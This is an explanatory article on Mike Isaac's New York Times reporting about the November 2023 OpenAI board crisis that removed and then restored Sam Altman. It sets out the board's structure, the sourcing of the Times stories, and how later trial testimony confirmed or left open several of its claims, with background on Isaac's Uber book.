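# Mike Isaac's New York Times reporting on the OpenAI board crisis, Meta and the AI race

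## Who is Mike Isaac, and what does a reader need to know about OpenAI in 2023?

Mike Isaac is a technology reporter at The New York Times who wrote *Super Pumped* (2019), a book about the ride-hailing company Uber. He co-wrote the paper's main accounts of a leadership crisis at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board voted on 16 November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The next day, in a statement on the company's website, the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (OpenAI, 2023). Five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman got his job back.

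Isaac had reported on technology companies for more than a decade before that story, and much of his work was about who held power inside them.

### From Wired to Silicon Valley correspondent

Isaac began as a music journalist for Paste Magazine and Performer and has a degree in English literature from the University of California, Berkeley, according to ProMarket's short biography, *Mike Isaac*. At Wired he wrote about the decline of once-great companies such as Hewlett-Packard and BlackBerry. He then covered social media companies as a senior editor at AllThingsD and Recode, two technology news sites. The Times hired him in 2014.

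Isaac made his name at the New York Times by covering Uber. In 2018 the paper's "Ouster at Uber" won the breaking news prize at the Gerald Loeb Awards, which honour business journalism. Isaac shared the prize with Farhad Manjoo, Kevin Roose and Ashwin Seshagiri (UCLA Anderson, 2018).

He then covered Meta, the owner of Facebook, for years. On his Times author page in 2024, Isaac said his beat included the company's virtual and augmented reality division and that he was always interested in stories about "bad behavior, corporate malfeasance and hypocrisy". In July 2025 the paper made him Silicon Valley correspondent and gave the Meta beat to Eli Tan, until then a Times fellow in San Francisco. *NY Times taps Tan to cover Meta, Isaac to cover Silicon Valley* (Roush, 2025) includes the memo in which the business editor, Ellen Pollock, announced the change to staff. Isaac's new brief was to do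 quick investigations, get to know investors and entrepreneurs, and look hard at technology leaders and their politics.

Pollock was praising a colleague, so her adjectives are weak evidence, but she was careful to write that Isaac had "covered or been part of teams that covered" the AI race, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and OpenAI's "leadership fracas". The OpenAI stories were group work, and everyone on the byline shares the credit or blame for them.

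### What *Super Pumped* reports

The book grew out of Isaac's five years covering Uber. He talked to more than 200 current and former employees, according to KQED's *'Super Pumped' Looks at Rise, Fall of Former Uber CEO*. Showtime made a television series of the book in 2022. Its central figure is Travis Kalanick, who advised Uber after Garrett Camp started it in 2009 and later replaced Ryan Graves, its first employee, as chief executive.

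Uber under Kalanick launched in cities where its service was not yet legal and kept operating until riders depended on it. Its engineers built a tool called Greyball to deceive the officials who tried to stop it. Isaac described these tactics in a 2019 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, and called Kalanick "unstoppably pugnacious".

Investors in a startup can normally keep its chief executive in check because their shares let them vote for directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Kalanick had reason to distrust this arrangement, because one of the venture capitalists behind his first company, the file-sharing service Scour, had turned on him. By Isaac's account, that affected how he dealt with investors from then on. At Uber, he put safeguards into the corporate charter that made him "very difficult to remove", as Isaac told the Wharton interviewer.

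Kalanick's supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each, gave him some of his protection. Google Ventures invested $250 million but got only ordinary shares, limited access to Uber's finances and an observer's seat on the board, according to You Exec's summary of the book.

In June 2016 Uber's shareholders agreed to enlarge the board from eight voting directors to eleven and let Kalanick choose the three new ones. These details come from the *Verified Complaint* in a lawsuit against Kalanick, so they are one side's account. Benchmark, a venture capital firm and one of Uber's biggest shareholders, filed the suit after he resigned. It claimed that Kalanick had been hiding "gross mismanagement" and that it would never have agreed to the change had it known. Kalanick called the suit "riddled with lies". But Fox Business' *Early Uber investor sues former CEO Travis Kalanick* reported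 the three seats as fact, adding that Kalanick had taken one of them after resigning and that the other two were empty.

In 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber, and more scandals followed. Fortune's *What Does a Management Shakeup Mean for Uber and Silicon Valley* (2017) reported that ten top executives had left by mid-June. The same article, citing the Times, said the board was divided: Bill Gurley of Benchmark and David Bonderman of the investment firm TPG were worried about the management, while Camp, Graves and Arianna Huffington supported Kalanick. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book, Gurley had already tried private advice and then public warnings on his blog about reckless spending in Silicon Valley. The investors who wanted Kalanick out could not count on the board or easily outvote him as shareholders. SiliconANGLE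 (2017), citing the news site Axios, reported that they needed the support of both Camp and Graves.

*Inside Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber CEO*, which Isaac wrote for the Times, describes how five large investors pushed Kalanick to resign. On 20 June 2017, while Kalanick was in Chicago to interview candidates for executive jobs, Matt Cohler and Peter Fenton of Benchmark paid him a surprise visit in a private room at a downtown hotel. They handed him a letter from the investors demanding that he resign before the end of the day. Kalanick balked, but he resigned within hours and kept a seat on the board.

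The letter could not itself dismiss Kalanick, and Isaac's explanation of why it worked is partly personal. He told the Wharton interviewer that Kalanick had been ready to fight through almost anything, but his mother had just died and the people around him were trying to push him out at the same time.

Isaac was not in that hotel room, so he relied on anonymous sources, people whom a reporter knows but does not name, for Kalanick's reaction. He could also cite the investors' letter. McGirt (2017), in *Travis Kalanick 2.0 Launches Today*, credited the Times with breaking the news and repeated its list of the five investors: Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments. When Fortune (2019) printed the full letter, it contained the same five names, followed by complaints about the scandals and the lack of a qualified chief financial officer. The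 part of the story that an outsider can check is therefore accurate, but the account of who said what in the room still depends on the people who talked to Isaac.

*Super Pumped* also has a fierce critic in Hubert Horan. *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* (Horan, 2019) reduced the book's argument to a story in which directors realised that Uber "had a Travis problem", forced Kalanick out and hired Dara Khosrowshahi to undo his work. Horan wrote that every part of that story was wrong, and he complained above all that Isaac had ignored Uber's economics. Isaac was aware of the economics, and told the Wharton interviewer that Uber might never be a profitable business. But Horan has a point, because the book is mostly about people and control, and a reader who wants to know whether the rides made money will need another source.

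### OpenAI's structure and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its long-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. Its founders wanted to pursue AGI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a return. They also thought the work would be fairly cheap. Backers committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*.

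By 2019 they had changed their minds about the cost. OpenAI (2019) announced an unusual for-profit subsidiary, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could make money from it, but only up to a limit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $1 million could get back at most $100 million. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive. The board's stated duty was to the mission of making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came before their own financial interest. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. The subsidiary's later operating agreement, which the campaigners at Not For Private Gain have quoted, also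 ranked the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on questions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. By 2023 the rule seems to have been stricter. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI, although in a statement that November OpenAI claimed this only of its independent directors, those who did not work at the company.

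Microsoft was by far OpenAI's biggest investor. It started with $1 billion, and its total investment had reached $13 billion by the time of the crisis, according to Fortune (2023). Meyer (2023) put its share of the subsidiary at 49%. But Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that it therefore had no power to help govern OpenAI.

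Microsoft did have leverage. Investors could perhaps hold back money they had promised, depending on the terms of each deal, and Microsoft could cut off the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on, as another article in Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine argued that Microsoft's billions amounted to implicit control. Formally he was wrong, since the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, but that power had not yet been tested against Microsoft's leverage.

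OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement through a restructuring announced in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. When the deal closed, the foundation held 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors.

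In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was president of the company and chairman of the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Six was very few for a company reportedly valued at $80 billion. Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, remarked at the time that companies of that size usually have eight to fifteen directors, with more board experience.

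The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reproduces the tax filing for 2021, which lists ten names, including both Toner, who joined that year, and Holden Karnofsky, who left. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd left the board in 2023. Hoffman said in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a rival AI company, Inflection. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Altman had insisted he go and that Hoffman resented it.

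Those departures shrank the board from nine to six, which lowered the number of votes needed to remove a director from five to four. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed and joined Altman and Brockman in opposing Altman's removal, it would have failed five to four. Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop it by himself, but that is a guess, and it is also unknown how any of the three would have voted. The three independent directors on the six-member board still needed a fourth vote, which could only come from someone who worked for Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

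## What did the Times report about Altman's firing and return?

Once they had Sutskever's vote, the directors could dismiss Altman. In OpenAI's announcement on 17 November, they wrote that his lack of candour had hindered the board's work, but they gave no example of anything he had said or hidden. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". Over the next four months, Isaac and his colleagues at The New York Times published three stories that tried to explain the dismissal, relying mostly on anonymous sources.

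### November 2023: the feud before the firing

In their first story, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year. They published it while Altman was still out of his job and updated it after he returned. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog as the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation".

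The Times's best evidence was an email from Altman to colleagues, which the reporters had seen. In it, he complained about a research paper co-written by Helen Toner, an independent director. He said that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

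The paper, *Decoding Intentions*, is mostly about something else. Toner and her co-authors wrote it for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and they asked how governments and companies can make promises about AI that others will believe. Their answer was "costly signals". CSET defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price, in money or reputation for example, if they back down. The authors described four kinds:

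- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* are built in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, as when a country agrees to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres.
- *Reducible costs* also come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret is one example.

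Toner and her co-authors applied this scheme to military AI, governments' talk of "democratic AI" and companies' releases of language models. OpenAI's trouble was with the discussion of language models, in which they praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

Toner defended the paper as academic work, but Altman's worry about regulators was understandable. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg story that ran in The Star, cited a person who said Altman feared that regulators would take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems. Still, removing a director over a passage in a think-tank paper would be a drastic response to that fear, and the other dispute in the November story may help explain why Altman went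 that far.

That dispute was over the board's three empty seats. The directors had vetted four candidates for one of them and could not agree on any, according to two people familiar with the board's deliberations. Metz and his co-authors wrote that the stalemate hardened the divide between Altman and Brockman on one side and other directors on the other. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who followed the crisis closely, argued from this that with Toner gone, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. Willison (2023) reposted the argument the day after Altman's return.

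Without Toner the board would have had five members, and Altman would have had a majority only if both Brockman and Sutskever sided with him. In October Altman could reasonably count on Sutskever, since Metz and colleagues reported that Sutskever was among the senior leaders who discussed whether Toner should go. Shortly afterwards Sutskever joined the directors who wanted to remove Altman. Still, Gwern was inferring a plan from its likely result, and none of the Times's sources described such a plan.

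The reporters also compared Sutskever's frustration with an episode in 2021. They wrote, citing three unnamed people familiar with the attempt, that a senior scientist who later left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. Anthropic denied this. A spokeswoman said the company's founders had negotiated their exit on mutually agreeable terms, and the company added in a second statement that there had been "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman" at the time they left. Unlike the dispute over Toner's paper, this claim came with no document, so readers had only the conflicting accounts of the unnamed sources and the company.

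### December 2023: the five days

On 9 December 2023 the Times published a much longer reconstruction, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz, Isaac and Karen Weise. It drew on interviews with more than 25 people with knowledge of the events. Weise covers Microsoft from Seattle, which probably helped with the scenes set there. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article in full.

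The Times reported that Sutskever and the three independent directors had been talking behind Altman's back for months. The directors worried that he was not telling them everything about an AI chip project he had discussed with investors in the Middle East in September. Sutskever had his own grievances. He believed Altman was disparaging the board to OpenAI's executives, and in October Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level. Two people said Sutskever then told several directors that he might quit, which the directors took as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false".

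The most damaging claim in the December story was that Altman had called other directors and told them Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman disputed the account, saying it "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but gave no other version of what he said.

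Part of this was already public. Charles Duhigg had reported in The New Yorker that Altman played directors against each other to force Toner out, as the technology site The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarised at the time. The Times added McCauley's name and her answer. Bloomberg's sources then supplied the words Altman had supposedly attributed to her, "Helen's obviously got to go." They also said that during the talks about his return Altman had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, and that the board feared such an apology would make one incident look like the whole reason for firing him, according to The Star. That offer, if Altman made it, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply. But the three outlets may have shared some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

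In March 2024 Altman publicly apologised for how he had treated a former director who he had thought was harming OpenAI, and said he should have shown "more grace and care". He did not say he had misquoted anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the statement, took the director to be Toner.

On 16 November, the four directors voted to fire Altman on a secret 15-minute video call. They moved fast because they feared Altman would rally his network if he heard of the plan, and OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said in public. Around noon on 17 November, Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined what he thought was a meeting with Sutskever and found the independent directors there too. When they told him he was fired, he asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive. Only five people were on that call, so the quote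 must come from one of them or from someone they told.

Altman changed his mind within hours, and the directors' silence helped him. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, phoned Adam D'Angelo, the third independent director, to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no and spoke only in generalities. The board then told about 15 OpenAI executives on a call that Altman had lied, but it could not elaborate for legal reasons. One employee shouted that it was a coup.

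On the same call, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner answered that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her answer became the best-known line of the crisis, and out of context it makes her sound indifferent to whether OpenAI survived. Metz and colleagues had already paraphrased it in November, citing three people on the call, and had given more of the context. Toner had tied the remark to the board's duty to humanity, and the directors thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman. Her answer was a correct reading of OpenAI's rules, but it was a terrible thing to say to executives who wanted to know whether they still had a company to run. They told the board to resign that night or they would all leave.

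Just before eight in the morning on 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise OpenAI. More than two dozen supporters gathered at his house in San Francisco to lobby for his return. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway had already urged him to fight. Murati joined the group and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief. Nadella, who by now felt sure that Altman had committed no malfeasance, gave him Microsoft's support and raised the possibility of a job at the company.

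Altman's side gave the directors until 10 a.m. on 19 November to resign. They did not, but they said they would accept his return if the two sides could agree on new board members. The talks stalled over who the new members would be, whether Altman should have a seat and whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the board chose Emmett Shear as the next interim chief executive. Shear was a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch and was outspoken about developing AI slowly and safely. He called a staff meeting, and about a dozen people came.

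Just before midnight on 19 November, Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a lab at Microsoft, and invited other OpenAI employees to join. By the next morning, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who also signed, wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Microsoft's offer made the letter so powerful. People rarely threaten to quit in such numbers because most of them would need to find other jobs, and Nadella had just removed that difficulty. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) includes a post in which Altman confirmed that he had decided on the Sunday evening to join Microsoft. It is unclear how many of the 700 would have left, but the directors could not test the threat without risking the company. Zvi pointed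 out that the letter committed nobody to anything, that refusing to sign it carried a risk, and that many of the signatories had a lot of money at stake in OpenAI.

On 21 November, D'Angelo proposed Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. With Summers set to join the board, Altman gave up his demand for a seat and agreed to an independent investigation. By late that day they had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, which would then consist of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. Microsoft would eventually get a nonvoting observer. Altman and Taylor confirmed these terms in messages to staff, and Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

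Mickle and his co-authors concluded that the fight had shown that Silicon Valley's elite and "deep-pocketed corporate interests" have the upper hand in AI's future. Their account mostly supports this, since OpenAI's biggest investor helped bring Altman back after the board had dismissed him. At Uber, investors had also prevailed, forcing out the chief executive themselves when they could not count on the board to do it. But OpenAI's directors won some concessions. They kept D'Angelo on the board, partly because they wanted someone there who would remember what had happened, a person told Bloomberg. They also got their investigation and kept Altman off the board until March 2024.

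The reporters' account of the cause is less convincing. They presented the ouster as the result of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige. They had some evidence, since two people told them that some directors thought ChatGPT's success was "antithetical to creating safe AI". Yet nearly every specific complaint in the story, such as those about the chip project, the empty seats and the calls about McCauley, is about honesty or control. A board could have fired the head of a company that had nothing to do with AI for the same reasons.

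### March 2024: Murati's part

The December story presents Murati as a bystander to Altman's firing. She learns that she will be interim chief executive, cannot tell Nadella why Altman was fired, and soon joins the campaign to bring him back. The reporters devoted one sentence to other employees' complaints about Altman. Three months later, Isaac and his colleagues described Murati's role very differently.

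*Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster* appeared on 7 March 2024, with Isaac's name first on the byline. Isaac (2024) wrote on X that Murati had "approached the board with concerns" about Altman's leadership in the weeks before his dismissal. According to the reporters' sources, she did so in October and told the board that Altman would first charm executives by telling them what they wanted to hear, then try to undermine their credibility if they still resisted or took too long to decide. She also told directors that she had earlier sent Altman a private memo about his behaviour, and she shared some of its details.

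Around the same time, the sources said, Sutskever approached directors with similar complaints. Some directors began to fear that both would leave if nobody dealt with Altman's behaviour, and that other talented people would follow.

The March story named an executive, identified a document and reported a motive for the board's action in November. Bloomberg had already reported in December that some executives had complained to the board but were wary of doing so because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Gwern's bibliography of the coverage also lists a Washington Post story from that month headlined "Warning from OpenAI leaders helped trigger Sam Altman's ouster". Naming Murati mattered because the board had chosen her to replace Altman. If the sources were right, the directors were promoting one of the people whose criticism had persuaded them, and they had some reason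 to expect her support.

Zvi doubted that the fear of losing two executives could be the main reason for the ouster. He argued that losing Murati and Sutskever would have hurt, but that firing Altman was bound to drive away other valuable people, starting with Brockman. He thought their complaints made more sense as the last of many provocations. He also noticed that the story didn't mention AI safety, Toner or the attempt to change the board. The omission is striking because in December the same newspaper had explained the crisis as a clash over AI's dangers. Perhaps the reporters saw no need to repeat themselves, but someone who read only the March story would have taken the ouster for a dispute about management.

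The reporters also mentioned a worry about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI had set up in late 2021 to invest in AI startups. Altman legally owned the fund, and some directors felt that this let it escape the nonprofit's oversight, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024). OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and had been the quickest way to get the fund running. Altman's ownership was already public by then, so the news was that it had bothered the board.

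Sutskever's lawyer denied that his client had approached the board about Altman. Murati also denied doing so in a note on OpenAI's internal Slack, which Isaac posted on X the same evening. "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam," she wrote. She said that individual directors had come to her, and that she had told them only what she had already told Altman. She said she had "fought their actions aggressively" and still found those actions perplexing. In a public statement, she accused the previous board of trying to "scapegoat" her with anonymous and misleading claims.

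Murati's denial covered only who had started the conversations and whether she was responsible for what the directors did next. She did not dispute that she had written to Altman or that she had criticised him to the directors before they fired him, which few people outside the company had known. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reported that the memo to Altman later surfaced in court. But Isaac had used the word "approached" in his announcement, and whether she went to the directors or they came to her matters a good deal to how her conduct looks. Zvi thought that both versions could be technically true.

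Readers also had reason to wonder who the sources were. The story came out a day before OpenAI announced its new directors and the end of the investigation, when anyone who had lost in November would want their side heard. Gwern read it as a last attack by Altman's opponents, and Murati plainly thought so too. Zvi added that the Times was suing OpenAI. The sources could still have been right, since people with a grudge often know the most. But the reporters described them only by their access, so nobody outside the paper could tell how many had been on the old board. When Murati left OpenAI that September, Fortune (2024) still reported both the Times's claim and her denial without choosing between them.

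## How well has the OpenAI reporting stood up to later evidence?

When Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, readers had only her word against that of the Times's anonymous sources. A lawsuit later gave them more evidence. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion in damages to the nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

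The jury therefore never ruled on whether Altman had misled his board. But Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, so they questioned under oath many of the people involved in the ouster and put their memos and text messages into evidence. These witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies, and Toner lost her board seat in the affair. Sutskever also told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, which gave him a reason not to damage it.

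The table shows how six of the Times's claims have fared.

| What the Times reported | Who disputed it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Murati wrote Altman a critical memo and took her concerns to the board | Murati, on who started the conversations | Memo confirmed; who spoke first is open |
| Sutskever took complaints about Altman to directors | His lawyer | Confirmed, though directors asked for the written version |
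| Sutskever told directors he might quit | His lawyer | Open |
| Altman told directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | OpenAI | Well supported, but without a document |
| Researchers, including one who later left to form Anthropic, tried to push Altman out | Anthropic | Open |
| Toner said that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission | Nobody | Confirmed |

### Murati's memo and her part in the ouster

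A trial exhibit now documents Murati's criticism of Altman's management. It is dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the ouster, and Field reported that she had apparently shared it with him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and that staff had to do everything at once and quickly. She also objected to hearing about his concerns from other people and asked him to bring them to her directly. She stood by these criticisms in her deposition, which the jury watched on video.

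Her testimony also matches the behaviour that the Times's sources described in March 2024. She said Altman told people what they wanted to hear, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that she said he was at times deceptive with her and others.

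Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. She also said Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her talks with the directors had been "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". So the Times was right that Murati played an important part in the firing. Its word "approached" is harder to defend, because the reported testimony doesn't establish whether Murati went to the directors or, as she insisted, they came to her.

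Murati's claim that she fought the board's actions also has problems. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Toner said Murati had been waiting after the firing to see which way the wind would blow, when "she was the wind", and called her "remarkably passive".

The text messages reflect better on Murati, at least from the Sunday onwards. She told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and her signature came first on the staff letter demanding that the board resign. She may well have wanted the directors to deal with Altman but not remove him, or have changed her mind when she saw the reaction.

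Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a book about Altman in 2025, added a reason for the directors' damaging silence. According to Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, the board was counting on Murati's support but felt it couldn't disclose that much of its information had come from her. Zvi pointed out that this doesn't explain why the directors couldn't say so to Murati herself.

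### Who asked for Sutskever's memo

In March 2024 the Times reported that Sutskever had approached directors with complaints about Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called this "categorically false". The best evidence is Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. He said the independent directors had asked him to prepare it. When Musk's lawyer asked which one, he said it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", but that all three might have asked together. He said he had already been discussing Altman with them when they asked for supporting screenshots.

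The lawyer's denial is therefore accurate only if it refers to the memo. As for the earlier conversations, Toner testified that the ouster began, in part, when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns, according to Newsday (2026). The Star had carried a similar account in December 2023, citing Bloomberg's sources, who said he had "appealed to the board". If Toner remembers correctly, the Times was right about this.

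The deposition also shows that Sutskever's discontent predated the grievances of October 2023. He said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not planned it because it was not feasible. He confirmed Hagey's account that he was waiting for the board's dynamics to change, and explained that he had needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about after several directors left in quick succession. The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd thus changed the arithmetic of the vote and also encouraged Sutskever, who cast the deciding vote.

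It is still unknown whether Sutskever threatened to resign. He said only that he thought dismissing Altman was the right action, and that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He withheld it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the independent directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

This evidence does not show that the memo's accusations were true. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had checked very little. For instance, the memo claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He did not speak to other people named in the memo either. "It didn't occur to me,"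 he said, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

That admission is uncomfortable for the directors, and it is also a reason for caution about the Times's sources. If several directors told reporters about the same complaint, they may all have been repeating something Murati had told Sutskever.

### McCauley, the 2021 attempt and Toner's remark

OpenAI disputed the McCauley claim at the time, but Toner has since accused Altman on the record of misleading the board more generally. On a podcast in May 2024, she said he had hampered the board for years by "withholding information", misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying" (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had lied to other directors while trying to push her out, but didn't quote him.

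At the trial, Altman said that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He was denying intent, which does not rule out that he said something about McCauley that she would not have accepted. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it, as the Times reported in November 2023. He thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. So Altman was lobbying against Toner and had found at least one director who agreed with him. But no message or recording of what Altman said about McCauley has come out, and he could have misunderstood her view rather than invented it.

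There is less evidence about 2021. Sutskever's memo mentioned Dario Amodei, the OpenAI researcher who left to help found Anthropic, only to say that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. The deposition is consistent with Anthropic's denial on this point, since it describes a demand to fire Brockman rather than an attempt to remove Altman. But a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos compiled by both Sutskever and Amodei, which the two reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei evidently had serious complaints about Altman, but it remains unproven that he and others took them to the board and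 asked it to act, as the Times's three sources said.

Toner's remark about destroying the company is much easier to check. Within weeks, she defended it to an interviewer, saying that OpenAI's destruction might align with its mission (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, who was on the call with the executives, confirmed the remark under oath and remembered her putting it "even more directly" than his paraphrase. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'".

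Sutskever also said that on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He didn't know which side had contacted the other first. Still, the episode suggests that Toner meant her remark seriously, because some of the directors were willing to give up OpenAI's independence if they thought the mission would survive.

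### Was it about safety?

The Times mostly did well on these checks of individual facts, but its explanation of the crisis has held up less well. On 20 November 2023, three days after the board fired Altman, Isaac appeared on the PBS NewsHour. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, suggested that the board had thought OpenAI's expansion was out of control and perhaps dangerous, and Isaac agreed. He called the directors "very ideologically driven" and said one of their big concerns was that AI could become a destructive force for humanity. He said Altman wanted to speed up development to make people's lives better. In PBS's *What led to the OpenAI leadership shakeup*, Isaac summed this up as "a battle of safety versus accelerationism", the latter being the view that the benefits of faster AI development outweigh its risks.

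Emmett Shear, the board's newly hired interim chief executive, contradicted this almost immediately. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

The law firm WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted because of a "breakdown in trust", not because of worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. A committee of OpenAI's new board had hired the firm in December 2023, and it conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the directors' original statement about Altman's lack of candour had accurately given their reasons. It also concluded that they had been within their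 rights to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

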